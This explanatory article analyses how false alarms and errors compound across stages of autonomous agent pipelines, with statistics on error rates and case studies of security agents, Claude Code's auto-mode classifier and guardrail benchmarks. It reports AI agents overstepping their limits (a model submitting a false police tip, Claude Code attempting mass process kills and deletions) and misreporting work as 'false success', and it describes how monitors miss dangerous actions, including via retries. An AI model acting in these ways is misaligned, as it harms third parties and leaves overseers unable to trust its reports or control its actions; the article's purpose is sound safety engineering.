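# Controlling false alarms that compound across the stages of autonomous agent pipelines

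## Pipelines, false alarms and the error rates used to measure them

An autonomous agent pipeline is a chain of steps, or stages, in which software, now usually built on large language models, takes in information, judges it and acts without a person approving each action. Each stage takes an input, produces a judgement or other output, and passes it on. Because later stages work mostly from what earlier ones passed on, an early mistake can reach the last stage looking like an established fact, and the pipeline acts on it. Statisticians know a good deal about limiting the mistakes of one stage, but it is much less obvious whether a limit at every stage also limits the wrongful actions at the end.

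### A pipeline that blocks accounts

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intruders, have dealt with false alarms for decades. Their monitoring tools produce far more alerts than people can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming for alerts labelled high severity. Both habits leave blind spots for attackers. Vendors now sell agents that read alerts and also respond to some threats. One product, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself when its confidence is high.

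A hypothetical agent of this sort, simpler than any on the market, reads a stream of alerts and can take one action, blocking a user's account. Each stage has a null hypothesis, a claim that the stage must find evidence against before it flags or acts.

| Stage | What it does | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reads each alert and flags those that look like an account takeover | The alert comes from ordinary activity by the account's owner |
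| Investigate | Gathers login records, device details and mailbox changes, and writes up a case | The records have an innocent explanation |
| Verify | Reads the case and approves or refuses a block | The owner still controls the account, so nothing warrants a block |
| Act | Chooses a response and carries it out | The facts do not warrant this response against this account |

All four nulls are versions of "this is not warranted", but they are different claims, and one can be false while another is true. If an attacker guesses at a password and fails, the first null is false (the activity was not the owner's) and the third is true (the owner still controls the account). A correct flag can therefore lead to a wrong block without a false alarm at the detect stage.

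The final check is the last test before an action. In the simplest design, the act stage only executes what the verify stage approved, so verification is the final check. If the act stage has to choose between actions, such as ending one session or locking the whole account, that choice is the final check.

Suppose a payroll clerk on holiday logs in from a hotel in Lisbon on a new laptop. The detect stage raises an alert. The investigate stage confirms the foreign address and the unknown device, and adds a mail-forwarding rule created the same morning, which the clerk had set up for the colleague covering the desk. The verify stage receives these three suspicious facts, all of them true, and approves the block, so the clerk loses access.

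The flag on the clerk's login was a false alarm, which means a stage flagged or passed on something that did not warrant it. The opposite error is a missed detection, where a stage fails to flag or pass on a real takeover. The lockout was a spurious action, which is an action the pipeline carries out when the facts do not warrant it. A false alarm that a later stage catches wastes some work, whereas a spurious action affects somebody outside the pipeline.

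Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model assigned to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the model as writing "I may have information regarding this case". The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists wrongly submitted sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action.

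### p-values and e-values

A language model asked for a judgement will return a verdict, or perhaps a confidence of 0.95, but nothing ties that number to how often the model is wrong. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out that ordinary anomaly detectors rank cases well but have the same defect, because an operator can't tell from their scores how many normal cases a given threshold will flag. Two kinds of number do come with a guarantee about error rates.

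The older one is the p-value. If the null is true, a valid p-value satisfies

$$P(p \le u) \le u \quad \text{for every } u \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A stage that flags whenever $p \le 0.05$ therefore flags a harmless case with probability at most 5%. This threshold is the test level, written $\alpha_i$ for the $i$-th test.

Hennhöfer and colleagues show how to turn a raw score into such a number by counting. Set aside $n$ alerts known to be harmless, score them, score the new alert by the same rule, and compute

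$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of harmless alerts scoring at least as high}}{n + 1}.$$

If 19 of 999 harmless alerts score at least as high as the new one, then $p = 20/1000 = 0.02$, and a stage testing at level 0.05 flags the new alert. The smallest p-value this stage can produce is 1/1000, which matters when a procedure requires very small p-values. The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that a harmless new alert must be statistically interchangeable with the 999. Alerts collected last winter may not meet that condition in the summer, when half the staff log in from hotels.

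The newer kind is the e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true:

$$E[e] \le 1.$$

Large e-values count against the null. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) distinguishes p-values, which are constrained in probability, from e-values, which are constrained in expectation, and describes e-values as generalised likelihood ratios. For example, suppose that a certain change to mailbox settings turns up in 40% of hijacked accounts and 2% of ordinary ones. Let $e$ be the frequency of the agent's finding in hijacked accounts divided by its frequency in ordinary ones: $0.40/0.02 = 20$ if the change is there, and $0.60/0.98 \approx 0.61$ if it is not. For an ordinary account, the expected value is $0.02 \times 20 + 0.98 \times 0.61$, which is 1 as required.

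An e-value also limits false alarms. *E-values* (2019) notes that, by Markov's inequality, an e-value exceeds a constant $c > 1$ with probability at most $1/c$ under the null. A stage that flags at $e \ge 20$ thus has a false alarm probability of at most 5%, and $1/e$ (capped at 1) is a valid p-value. These limits can be loose. The mailbox change occurs in only 2% of ordinary accounts, but Markov's inequality guarantees only 5%. However, e-values are easier to combine than p-values, whose average is not always a p-value. The average of several e-values for the same null is also an e-value, however the evidence behind them is related, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations.

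### Why a 5% false positive rate can mean 85% false flags

People often misread a p-value below 0.05 as a 5% chance that the flag is wrong. When the events being flagged are rare, the actual chance is much higher.

Let 1,000 alerts reach the detect stage, of which 10 come from real takeovers and 990 are harmless. The stage flags 5% of harmless alerts and catches 90% of real ones. On average it then raises $0.05 \times 990 = 49.5$ false flags and $0.90 \times 10 = 9$ true ones, 58.5 in all. The two error rates have the same numerator and different denominators:

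$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false flags}}{\text{harmless alerts}} = \frac{49.5}{990} = 5\%$$

$$\text{false share of flags} = \frac{\text{false flags}}{\text{all flags}} = \frac{49.5}{58.5} \approx 85\%$$

The second figure matters most to the people who handle the flags and the owners of the flagged accounts. It depends on the base rate, the share of real cases in the alert stream, so a detector with excellent test results can still be useless where real cases are rare. To bring the false share down to 10% while still catching nine takeovers, the stage could raise only one false flag per 990 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of about 0.1%, or one-fiftieth of the earlier rate.

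A base rate of 1% is also generous. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 500 false flags and 0.9 true ones per 10,000 alerts. Other centres will differ, but they treat the low base rate as a basic statistical obstacle in alert triage, and it seems hard to avoid because most logins are legitimate.

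The calculation also shows why a pipeline has later stages. Of the 58.5 flags that reach the investigate stage, 15% are real, compared with 1% of the original alerts. How that share changes at the following stages depends on how those stages are connected.

### Error rates for many tests

A false positive rate describes one test on one harmless case. Once a stage makes many tests, its designer has to decide what to limit about the whole collection. Write $R$ for the number of flags and $V$ for the number of false ones. If a stage raises 20 flags and 3 are false, then $R = 20$, $V = 3$ and the false share for that batch is 3/20, or 15%. The standard error rates are averages over what might have happened, so one batch is not enough to illustrate them. Imagine that the stage has four equally likely kinds of day:

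| Day | Flags ($R$) | False flags ($V$) | Any false flag? | False share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | Yes | 0.15 |
| B | 5 | 0 | No | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | No | 0 |

The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests:

$$\text{FWER} = P(V \ge 1).$$

Two of the four kinds of day contain a false flag, so the FWER is 50%. Day A, with three false flags, counts the same as day C, with one.

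The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false flags among all flags. It counts a day without flags as zero, which is the purpose of the maximum in the denominator:

$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right].$$

Here it is $(0.15 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4$, or about 29%.

The marginal false discovery rate (mFDR) divides one expectation by the other:

$$\text{mFDR} = \frac{E[V]}{E[R]}.$$

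An average day has 1 false flag and 6.5 flags in total, so the mFDR is about 15%. Many versions add a constant to the denominator, and a constant of 1 lowers the figure to 13%. The mFDR is easier to handle mathematically than the FDR, but people usually regard it as a weaker target because it pools busy and quiet days. Day C, when the only flag was false, barely affects the total. The mFDR can also exceed the FDR. If 15 of the 20 flags on day A were false and the single flag on day C were correct, the FDR would be 19% and the mFDR 58%.

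Which rate to limit depends on what a false flag leads to. Robertson and Wason (2018), in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research*, consider the FWER most appropriate where a single false rejection would spoil the whole conclusion, as in a trial that takes one treatment forward. They favour the FDR for a search through many genes with a replication study to follow. In the agent, the detect stage resembles the gene search because someone or something will recheck its flags. The act stage is closer to the single-treatment trial, at least if one wrong action can do serious damage.

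The FDR and the FWER are closer than this suggests when real cases are rare. The share of a batch's flags that are false can never exceed 1, and it is zero unless the batch contains a false flag, so the FDR is at most the FWER. If a batch contains no real takeover, any flag in it is false and a single flag makes the share 1, so the two rates are equal for such batches. At a base rate of 0.01%, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 alerts would contain no takeover (if takeovers occurred independently), so a designer who chooses the FDR because it is more lenient gains little leniency.

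None of these rates counts missed detections. A stage that never flags anything has an FWER, an FDR and an mFDR (with the constant added) of zero, so any comparison of methods also needs their power, the share of real cases they catch.

### Testing without knowing what comes next

The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts all $N$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ where the p-value is at most $i\alpha/N$, and flags the first $i$ p-values. With $N = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.0005 for the smallest p-value, 0.001 for the second smallest, and so on.

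An agent that runs continuously has neither the ranking nor $N$, because alerts keep arriving. The number of cases that reach the verify stage depends on how many the earlier stages passed. The number of tests per case also varies, because an investigating agent chooses each query based on the last answer, so one case may take three tests and another forty. The agent also can't wait until midnight to rank the day's alerts, because an intruder who got in at nine in the morning will have finished by then.

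Statisticians call this setting online testing (the word has nothing to do with the internet). Hypotheses arrive one after another, and the procedure must decide on each without seeing later p-values or knowing how many will follow. In the formulation that Robertson and Wason use, each test level may depend only on the decisions already made:

$$\alpha_i = \alpha_i(R_1, R_2, \ldots, R_{i-1}),$$

where $R_j$ is 1 if test $j$ led to a flag and 0 if it did not. Their own example comes from medicine: a platform trial, in which new treatments join while the trial is under way and investigators judge each one as soon as its data are ready. Online procedures for the FDR handle the problem by treating the permitted error as a budget, which each test draws down and each discovery partly refills.

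## How false alarms add or multiply depending on how stages are connected

An error budget limits the false alarms of a single stage, but how many of them cause spurious actions depends on how the stages are connected. Two detectors that each flag 5% of harmless cases can trigger an action on about 10% of harmless cases if one alarm is enough, or on 0.25% if both are required. In the formulas below, $f_i$ is the false positive rate of stage $i$.

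### One alarm is enough

Suppose that the account-blocking agent locks an account as soon as any of its detectors fires. A harmless login gets through only if every detector stays quiet. If $k$ detectors err independently, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_k).$$

If any one detector can trigger an alarm and the detectors err independently, two detectors with a 5% false alarm rate have a combined rate of 9.75%, four have 18.5% and ten have about 40%. When the individual rates $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are small, the combined rate is close to their sum, $f_1 + \dots + f_k$, so people say that false alarms add. The combined rate never exceeds this sum, even when the detectors' errors are related.

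Detection rates (the power of each stage) follow the same formula. Two detectors that each catch 90% of takeovers together catch 99% if their misses are independent. This connection suits a designer who fears a missed takeover much more than a wrongly locked account.

### Every stage must confirm

Now suppose that the agent acts only if every stage agrees. Write $F_i$ for the event that stage $i$ raises a false alarm on a harmless case. The chain rule of probability gives

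$$P(F_1 \cap F_2 \cap \dots \cap F_k) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_k \mid F_1, \dots, F_{k-1}).$$

This product is exact even when the stages' errors are dependent. Each factor after the first is a conditional false positive rate, which is how often the stage flags harmless cases that every earlier stage has also flagged. Testing a stage on ordinary harmless cases measures its ordinary rate $f_i$ instead. A designer can substitute the ordinary rates for the conditional ones only if the stages err independently.

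Detection rates multiply too, so each added stage also loses some real cases. Of the 1,000 alerts in the earlier example, the detect stage passed on 49.5 false flags and 9 true ones. A second, independent stage with the same rates (5% and 90%) leaves about 2.5 false flags and 8.1 true ones, which cuts the false share from 85% to 23%. A third cuts it to below 2%, but the pipeline then misses 27% of takeovers. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of language-model tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks to find a system's weaknesses), recommends such a cascade most strongly where real cases are rare, because every false alarm takes a human reviewer's time.

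Multiplying the rates assumes that a refusal is final. If the investigate stage can rewrite a refused case and resubmit it, the verifier has to refuse every version of a false alarm to stop it. If the verifier has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each version, and its errors are independent, the chance of a wrong approval over five submissions is 23%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly limits its product rules for agent steps to agents that cannot retry a failed step.

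### When stages make the same mistakes

Independence is doubtful when two stages use the same model or read the same evidence. For two stages, a single number captures the dependence: the correlation $\rho$ between their false alarms on harmless cases. Lin and colleagues give the formula for two steps that both succeed, and the algebra is the same for two stages that both err:

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = f_1 f_2 + \rho\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)}\sqrt{f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

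If two stages have false alarm rates $f_1 = f_2 = 5\%$ and their errors have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, the probability that both flag a harmless case is $0.0025 + 0.5 \times 0.0475 = 0.02625$, or about 2.6%. That is about ten times the 0.25% expected if the errors were independent. The probability that at least one stage flags the case is $f_1 + f_2 - 0.02625$, or about 7.4%.

| Correlation | Both stages err | At least one errs | Second stage's error rate after a false alarm by the first |
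|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 9.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 7.4% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

Every row has the same average number of errors, ten per hundred harmless cases. Positive correlation makes more of these errors fall on the same cases, so fewer cases have any error and more have two. This slightly lowers the false alarm rate of a pipeline that acts on any alarm, but greatly raises the rate of one that relies on confirmation. In the alert example, a correlation of 0.5 would let 26 false flags through the second stage instead of 2.5, and 76% of the remaining flags would be false (if the stages' detections stay independent). Negative correlation would help confirmation, but with two 5% false alarm rates, $\rho$ can't fall below about −0.05.

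In longer chains, as Lin and colleagues point out, correlations between pairs of steps no longer determine the joint probability. Their result for a chain of any length, rewritten for false alarms, is

$$P(F_k \mid \text{all earlier stages erred}) = f_k + \rho_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}\sqrt{\frac{1-A}{A}},$$

where $A$ is the probability that all earlier stages err together and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that joint error and an error at stage $k$. The last factor becomes very large when $A$ is small. Take two independent stages at 5%, so that $A = 0.0025$, and add a third at 5% with $\rho_3 = 0.1$. Most people would call that correlation negligible, yet the third stage's error rate on the cases that reach it is about 49%.

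The size of these correlations has to be measured in running agents, but some designs make them more likely. *Agentic Security* warns that two stages using the same model family with different prompts tend to fail on the same inputs, which makes them "one detector with extra latency". It recommends that the second stage use another provider's model, another kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake.

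### When a false output becomes the next stage's evidence

Confirmation works best when each stage looks at the case itself. In many pipelines the later stage reads only what the earlier one wrote. Let $W$ be the event that the investigate stage's report on a harmless account contains a false claim, and $S$ the event that the verifier approves a block. Then

$$P(S) = P(W)\,P(S \mid W) + P(\text{not } W)\,P(S \mid \text{not } W).$$

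Suppose a tenth of reports contain a false claim, and the verifier wrongly approves 60% of blocks when the report contains one and 5% when it doesn't. The overall rate of wrong approvals is $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, or 10.5%, about twice the rate in a test on accurate reports. The verifier may have reasoned well in the extra cases. A better reasoner given the same report would also approve many of them, and only evidence from outside the report would help.

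In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) uses the term "false success" for a common false claim of this kind, in which an agent says it has finished a task but the database shows it has not. In simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families, false success made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. If the task was to issue a refund, for example, everyone downstream treats the matter as closed, so the refund never goes out and nobody looks for it.

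Asking another language model to judge the transcript did not help much. Advani tried five judge models, all now old, and measured how often each ranked a false success as more suspicious than a real one, where 50% is guessing. No configuration got above 65%, even when the judge had the full task specification. Advani looked for the cause in three of the judges and found that confident closing language raised the "completed" score by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had done the work. On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false success fell to 3% of failures. That fits the formula, although Advani had only one such domain and 15 cases in it.

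A simple text classifier trained on labelled transcripts did much better than the judges:

| Share of transcripts flagged | False successes caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% |

The middle row implies that about 7% of these transcripts were false successes. Out of 1,000 transcripts, the classifier flags 100 and is right about 50. The other 50 are among the 930 real successes, which gives a false positive rate of 5.4%. If only 1% of transcripts were false successes, only 12% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which transcripts a person should read. If every flag at the 10% setting automatically triggered a second refund, half of those refunds would be mistaken.

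Requiring the best judge to confirm each flag would not fix the design. At the same flag rate, that judge caught only 13% of false successes, and two stages that must agree can't catch more than the weaker one catches alone.

### When one finding starts several actions

A single false finding can also trigger many wrong actions. Suppose the agent decides that an attacker has broken into a shared login server and blocks all 200 accounts that used it that morning. If such a finding is false with probability $f$ and triggers $m$ actions, the expected number of wrong actions is $mf$, the same as for $m$ separate tests with false positive rate $f$, but the distribution is very different. With $f = 5\%$ and $m = 200$, both designs average ten wrong blocks. Separate, independent tests nearly always produce at least a few wrong blocks and rarely more than 20, while the shared finding produces none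 95% of the time and 200 the other 5%.

The familywise error rate makes the shared finding look far safer (5% against almost 100%) because it doesn't count how many wrong actions occur together. Limiting the number of actions per finding addresses the risk of many wrong actions at once. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software on a computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

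### The two-stage check in Claude Code

That check is part of auto mode, in which a classifier handles the approvals that a user would otherwise click through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip the classifier. Most other actions first go through a fast filter, which answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model rechecks the same input, this time reasoning before it answers. The system blocks the action only if this second stage confirms the flag.

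Here a false alarm stops an action that should have gone ahead and a miss lets a spurious action through, which is the reverse of what happens in the account-blocking agent. The probabilities still multiply in the same way.

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action missed | 6.6% | 17% |
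| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Dividing the rates for both stages together by the filter's rates gives the second stage's conditional rates. The second stage confirms $0.4/8.5$, or about 4.7%, of the filter's flags on harmless actions, and $83/93.4$, or about 89%, of its flags on overeager actions. It therefore removes about 95% of the false alarms but also releases about 11% of the overeager actions that the filter caught. The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the false positive rate because it represents only nine of 52 overeager actions, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

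We can't tell from these figures whether the second stage adds information or only applies a stricter threshold, because Anthropic runs it only on actions the filter has flagged and has not published its error rates on other actions. If the second stage would flag almost nothing that the filter lets pass, its error rates alone would be about 0.4% and 17%, and the filter would only save computing time. That would fit the warning in *Agentic Security* about giving one model two prompts, except that this arrangement reduces the delay.

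To guard against false premises, Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so the agent can't argue for approval. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it. Delegation can also introduce a false premise. When one agent hands work to a subagent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so an unauthorised task looks authorised within the subagent's context. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, while the user's original request is still visible.

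Even at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless checked actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false block ($1 - 0.996^{100}$), if errors are independent. With the filter alone, a false block would be practically certain. If errors clustered, the chance would be below 33%, because the same average number of blocks would fall in fewer sessions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a test of monitors for agents that leak information, found such clustering and concluded that a per-call alarm rate is not enough to tell how many runs a monitor would halt.

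If each false block ended the session, a third of those long sessions would fail needlessly. Instead, Anthropic tells the agent why the action was blocked and instructs it to look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. The system stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and then asks a person or, if nobody is available, ends the process. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance of three given attempts all being falsely blocked would be about one in 15 million. The real figure must be higher, because a retry often resembles the blocked action and the classifier may misread it in the same way. If an attempt that followed a false block had a 50% chance of being falsely blocked too, nearly one in ten sessions of 100 actions would reach three blocks in a row.

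Other approval gates have disrupted benign work only slightly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a gate that compared actions with the user's own restrictions raised five false alerts at 120 benign checkpoints. In separate sets of 120 benign runs, completions fell from 104 to 100 with one agent and from 110 to 106 with another.

Retries also make a dangerous action more likely to get through. If the classifier misses 17% of overeager actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that tries three times for the same forbidden result gets at least one attempt through with probability $1 - 0.83^3$, or 43%. A cap on consecutive blocks therefore limits misses as well as interruptions.

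### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by mid-November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. With the August release, Anthropic published new figures for misses but no new false positive rate. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

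Anthropic also had a vendor insert one dangerous command into the permission prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own code, so people may be more careful in real projects.

The published overlap lets us apply the two-stage formula to real data. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed, and both blocked 137. Their decisions are only slightly correlated, at about 0.09. If either could block a command, the pair would catch 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. If both had to agree, they would catch 13%.

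Two independent groups have measured false positives, with very different results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk of the task was not. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones and missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload. At a 31.9% false positive rate, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about 3% of the time even if the errors were independent, so a limit on consecutive blocks that causes no trouble in ordinary coding could regularly interrupt ambiguous work.

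In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the safe versions (95% interval 1.5% to 9.7%). This rate is per task, so it is not directly comparable with 0.4% per action, and the classifier ran on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands, so a block on these tasks was no evidence of danger, despite the low false positive rate.

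### Where the check sits and what it can see

A checker's error rates change depending on where it is placed in a pipeline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six guardrails to a simulated household robot and tested each on 300 safe tasks and on harmful instructions disguised to get past it. The results below are for text-only checks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the robot's planner.

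| Guardrail | What it checks | Safe tasks blocked | Attacks it never stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The instruction | 2.68% | 40.31% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | The plan | 18.39% | 48.33% |
| EMBGuard | The instruction | 18.06% | 32.06% |
| EMBGuard | The plan | 26.76% | 40.29% |
| AgentSpec | Each action | 3.68% | 79.86% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | 74.92% | 22.54% |

Wang and colleagues tested two models in two places, and both raised more false alarms and missed more attacks on the plan. A stricter threshold can't explain this, since it would have reduced the misses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. With GPT-4o as the planner, Llama Guard's false alarm rate on plans was 21.67%.

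However, guardrails at the same position in a pipeline can have very different false alarm rates. AgentSpec and RoboSafe both check each action just before the robot carries it out, but with GPT-4o as the planner, AgentSpec blocked 3.36% of safe tasks and RoboSafe blocked 91%. The robot completed 11% of the safe tasks with RoboSafe and 65% without a guardrail.

Putting Llama Guard at both points, so that either check can stop a task, would block between 18.4% and 21.1% of safe tasks. The second check would give more protection if it had new information, and Wu and colleagues tested this on their twin tasks. An approver that read the whole dialogue blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When the same model also predicted each command's effects from the files it could read, harm fell from 17.6% to 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. When the approver instead saw what the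 command had done in an isolated copy of the workspace, harm was 7.8% and false blocks fell to 1.0%.

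## What measurements show about errors passing between agents

The formulas for connected stages need error rates and correlations that only experiments can supply. The simplest model avoids the correlations by assuming that every step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and that no step repairs an earlier mistake. A run of $t$ steps is then free of errors with probability $p^t$, which falls to a chosen level $s$ after about

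$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With 99% accuracy per step, a run has an even chance of containing an error after 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it takes 693.

Most experiments that test this model count errors of every kind. Of those described here, only two report a false alarm rate, one in a task that involves spotting duplicates and one in a search for faulty agents.

### Errors in a model's own history

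Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a long task made of easy steps. Each turn, the model received a five-letter word, looked up its number in a dictionary it had been given, and added that number to a running total. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tried were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

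The error rate rose during the run, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because the model was reading its own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was fully correct, so length had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased. They call the effect of past errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a transcript full of errors probably continues with more errors. Over 100 turns, length barely affected models with over 200 billion parameters, but inserted errors still made them less accurate.

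By contrast, when Qwen3 models could reason before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even if every earlier answer was wrong. However, the measure counts an update as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, whether or not that total was right, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning models repair an inherited mistake or only avoid adding new ones.

For models without reasoning, deleting all but the most recent turns reduced self-conditioning. That suits a running total, where only the last value matters, but an agent investigating an account can't safely discard login records it read an hour ago. Telling models to recheck their total every turn had mixed results, partly because rechecking filled the context window.

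In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had seen, add two integers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The model made no counting mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered one line of the model's history so that the count was 10 too high, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When each later message was preceded by a reminder of the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. The model still added one correctly each time, so the error persisted because each step used the previous false count as evidence, with no rise in the step's own error rate.

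The duplicate test measured false alarms directly. In the first 200 steps, the model wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new codes as a duplicate. In the last 200, it wrongly flagged 39 of 3,740, or about 1%. On a second machine, the false alarms rose from 1 to 56. A false positive rate measured on short runs would therefore have been far too low for long ones (about forty times too low on the first machine, though a ratio based on one early error is very uncertain). Time, context length and the number of codes to remember all grew together, so Serval could not determine which was responsible.

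*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores the distortion in each of $T$ successive tool responses between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. It proves that the total strays from its expected value by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, and reports the same pattern in three older models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A sum of $T$ scores that are each at most 1 can never exceed $T$, so exponential growth was already impossible, although the paper presents its result as ruling it out. The $\sqrt{T}$ limit is more informative, but it assumes that the influence of an early response shrinks by a constant factor at each step, and the influence of Serval's altered counter did not fade in this way. Checking against an authoritative source about every nine steps, as the paper proposes, would help whether or not early errors fade.

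### Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated run

Asking the agent how confident it is at each step does not avoid these complications, because multiplying even calibrated confidences can still give the wrong probability that the whole run succeeds. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the steps to which the agent assigns 80% succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin. Suppose that two steps both succeed when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% is calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds on tails, the product is still 25%, but the run never succeeds.

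They also limit how wrong the product can be. Let $p_k$ be the overall success probability of step $k$, $q_k$ its success probability once all earlier steps have succeeded, and $R$ the probability that all $T$ steps succeed. By the chain rule, $R$ is the product of the $q_k$. Now replace each $q_k$ with $p_k$, one at a time. Every other factor is at most 1, so each replacement changes the product by at most $|q_k - p_k|$. Adding up the changes gives

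$$\left|R - \prod_{k=1}^{T} p_k\right| \le \sum_{k=2}^{T} |q_k - p_k|.$$

The first step has no term because nothing comes before it. Each later gap depends on what Lin and colleagues call prefix coupling, the correlation between success at step $k$ and success at every earlier step. The bound is most useful for short runs. In a typical 20-step run, it exceeds 1, and so rules nothing out, once the coupling reaches about 0.13.

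To measure the dependence, they first gave Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions, either in one conversation or in separate ones. Each of the four conditions had 150 chains.

| Questions | Conversation | Correlation between step errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Shared | 0.089 (0.023 to 0.159) |
| GSM8K | Separate | 0.000 (−0.072 to 0.086) |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Shared | 0.001 (−0.069 to 0.086) |
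| TriviaQA | Separate | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.095) |

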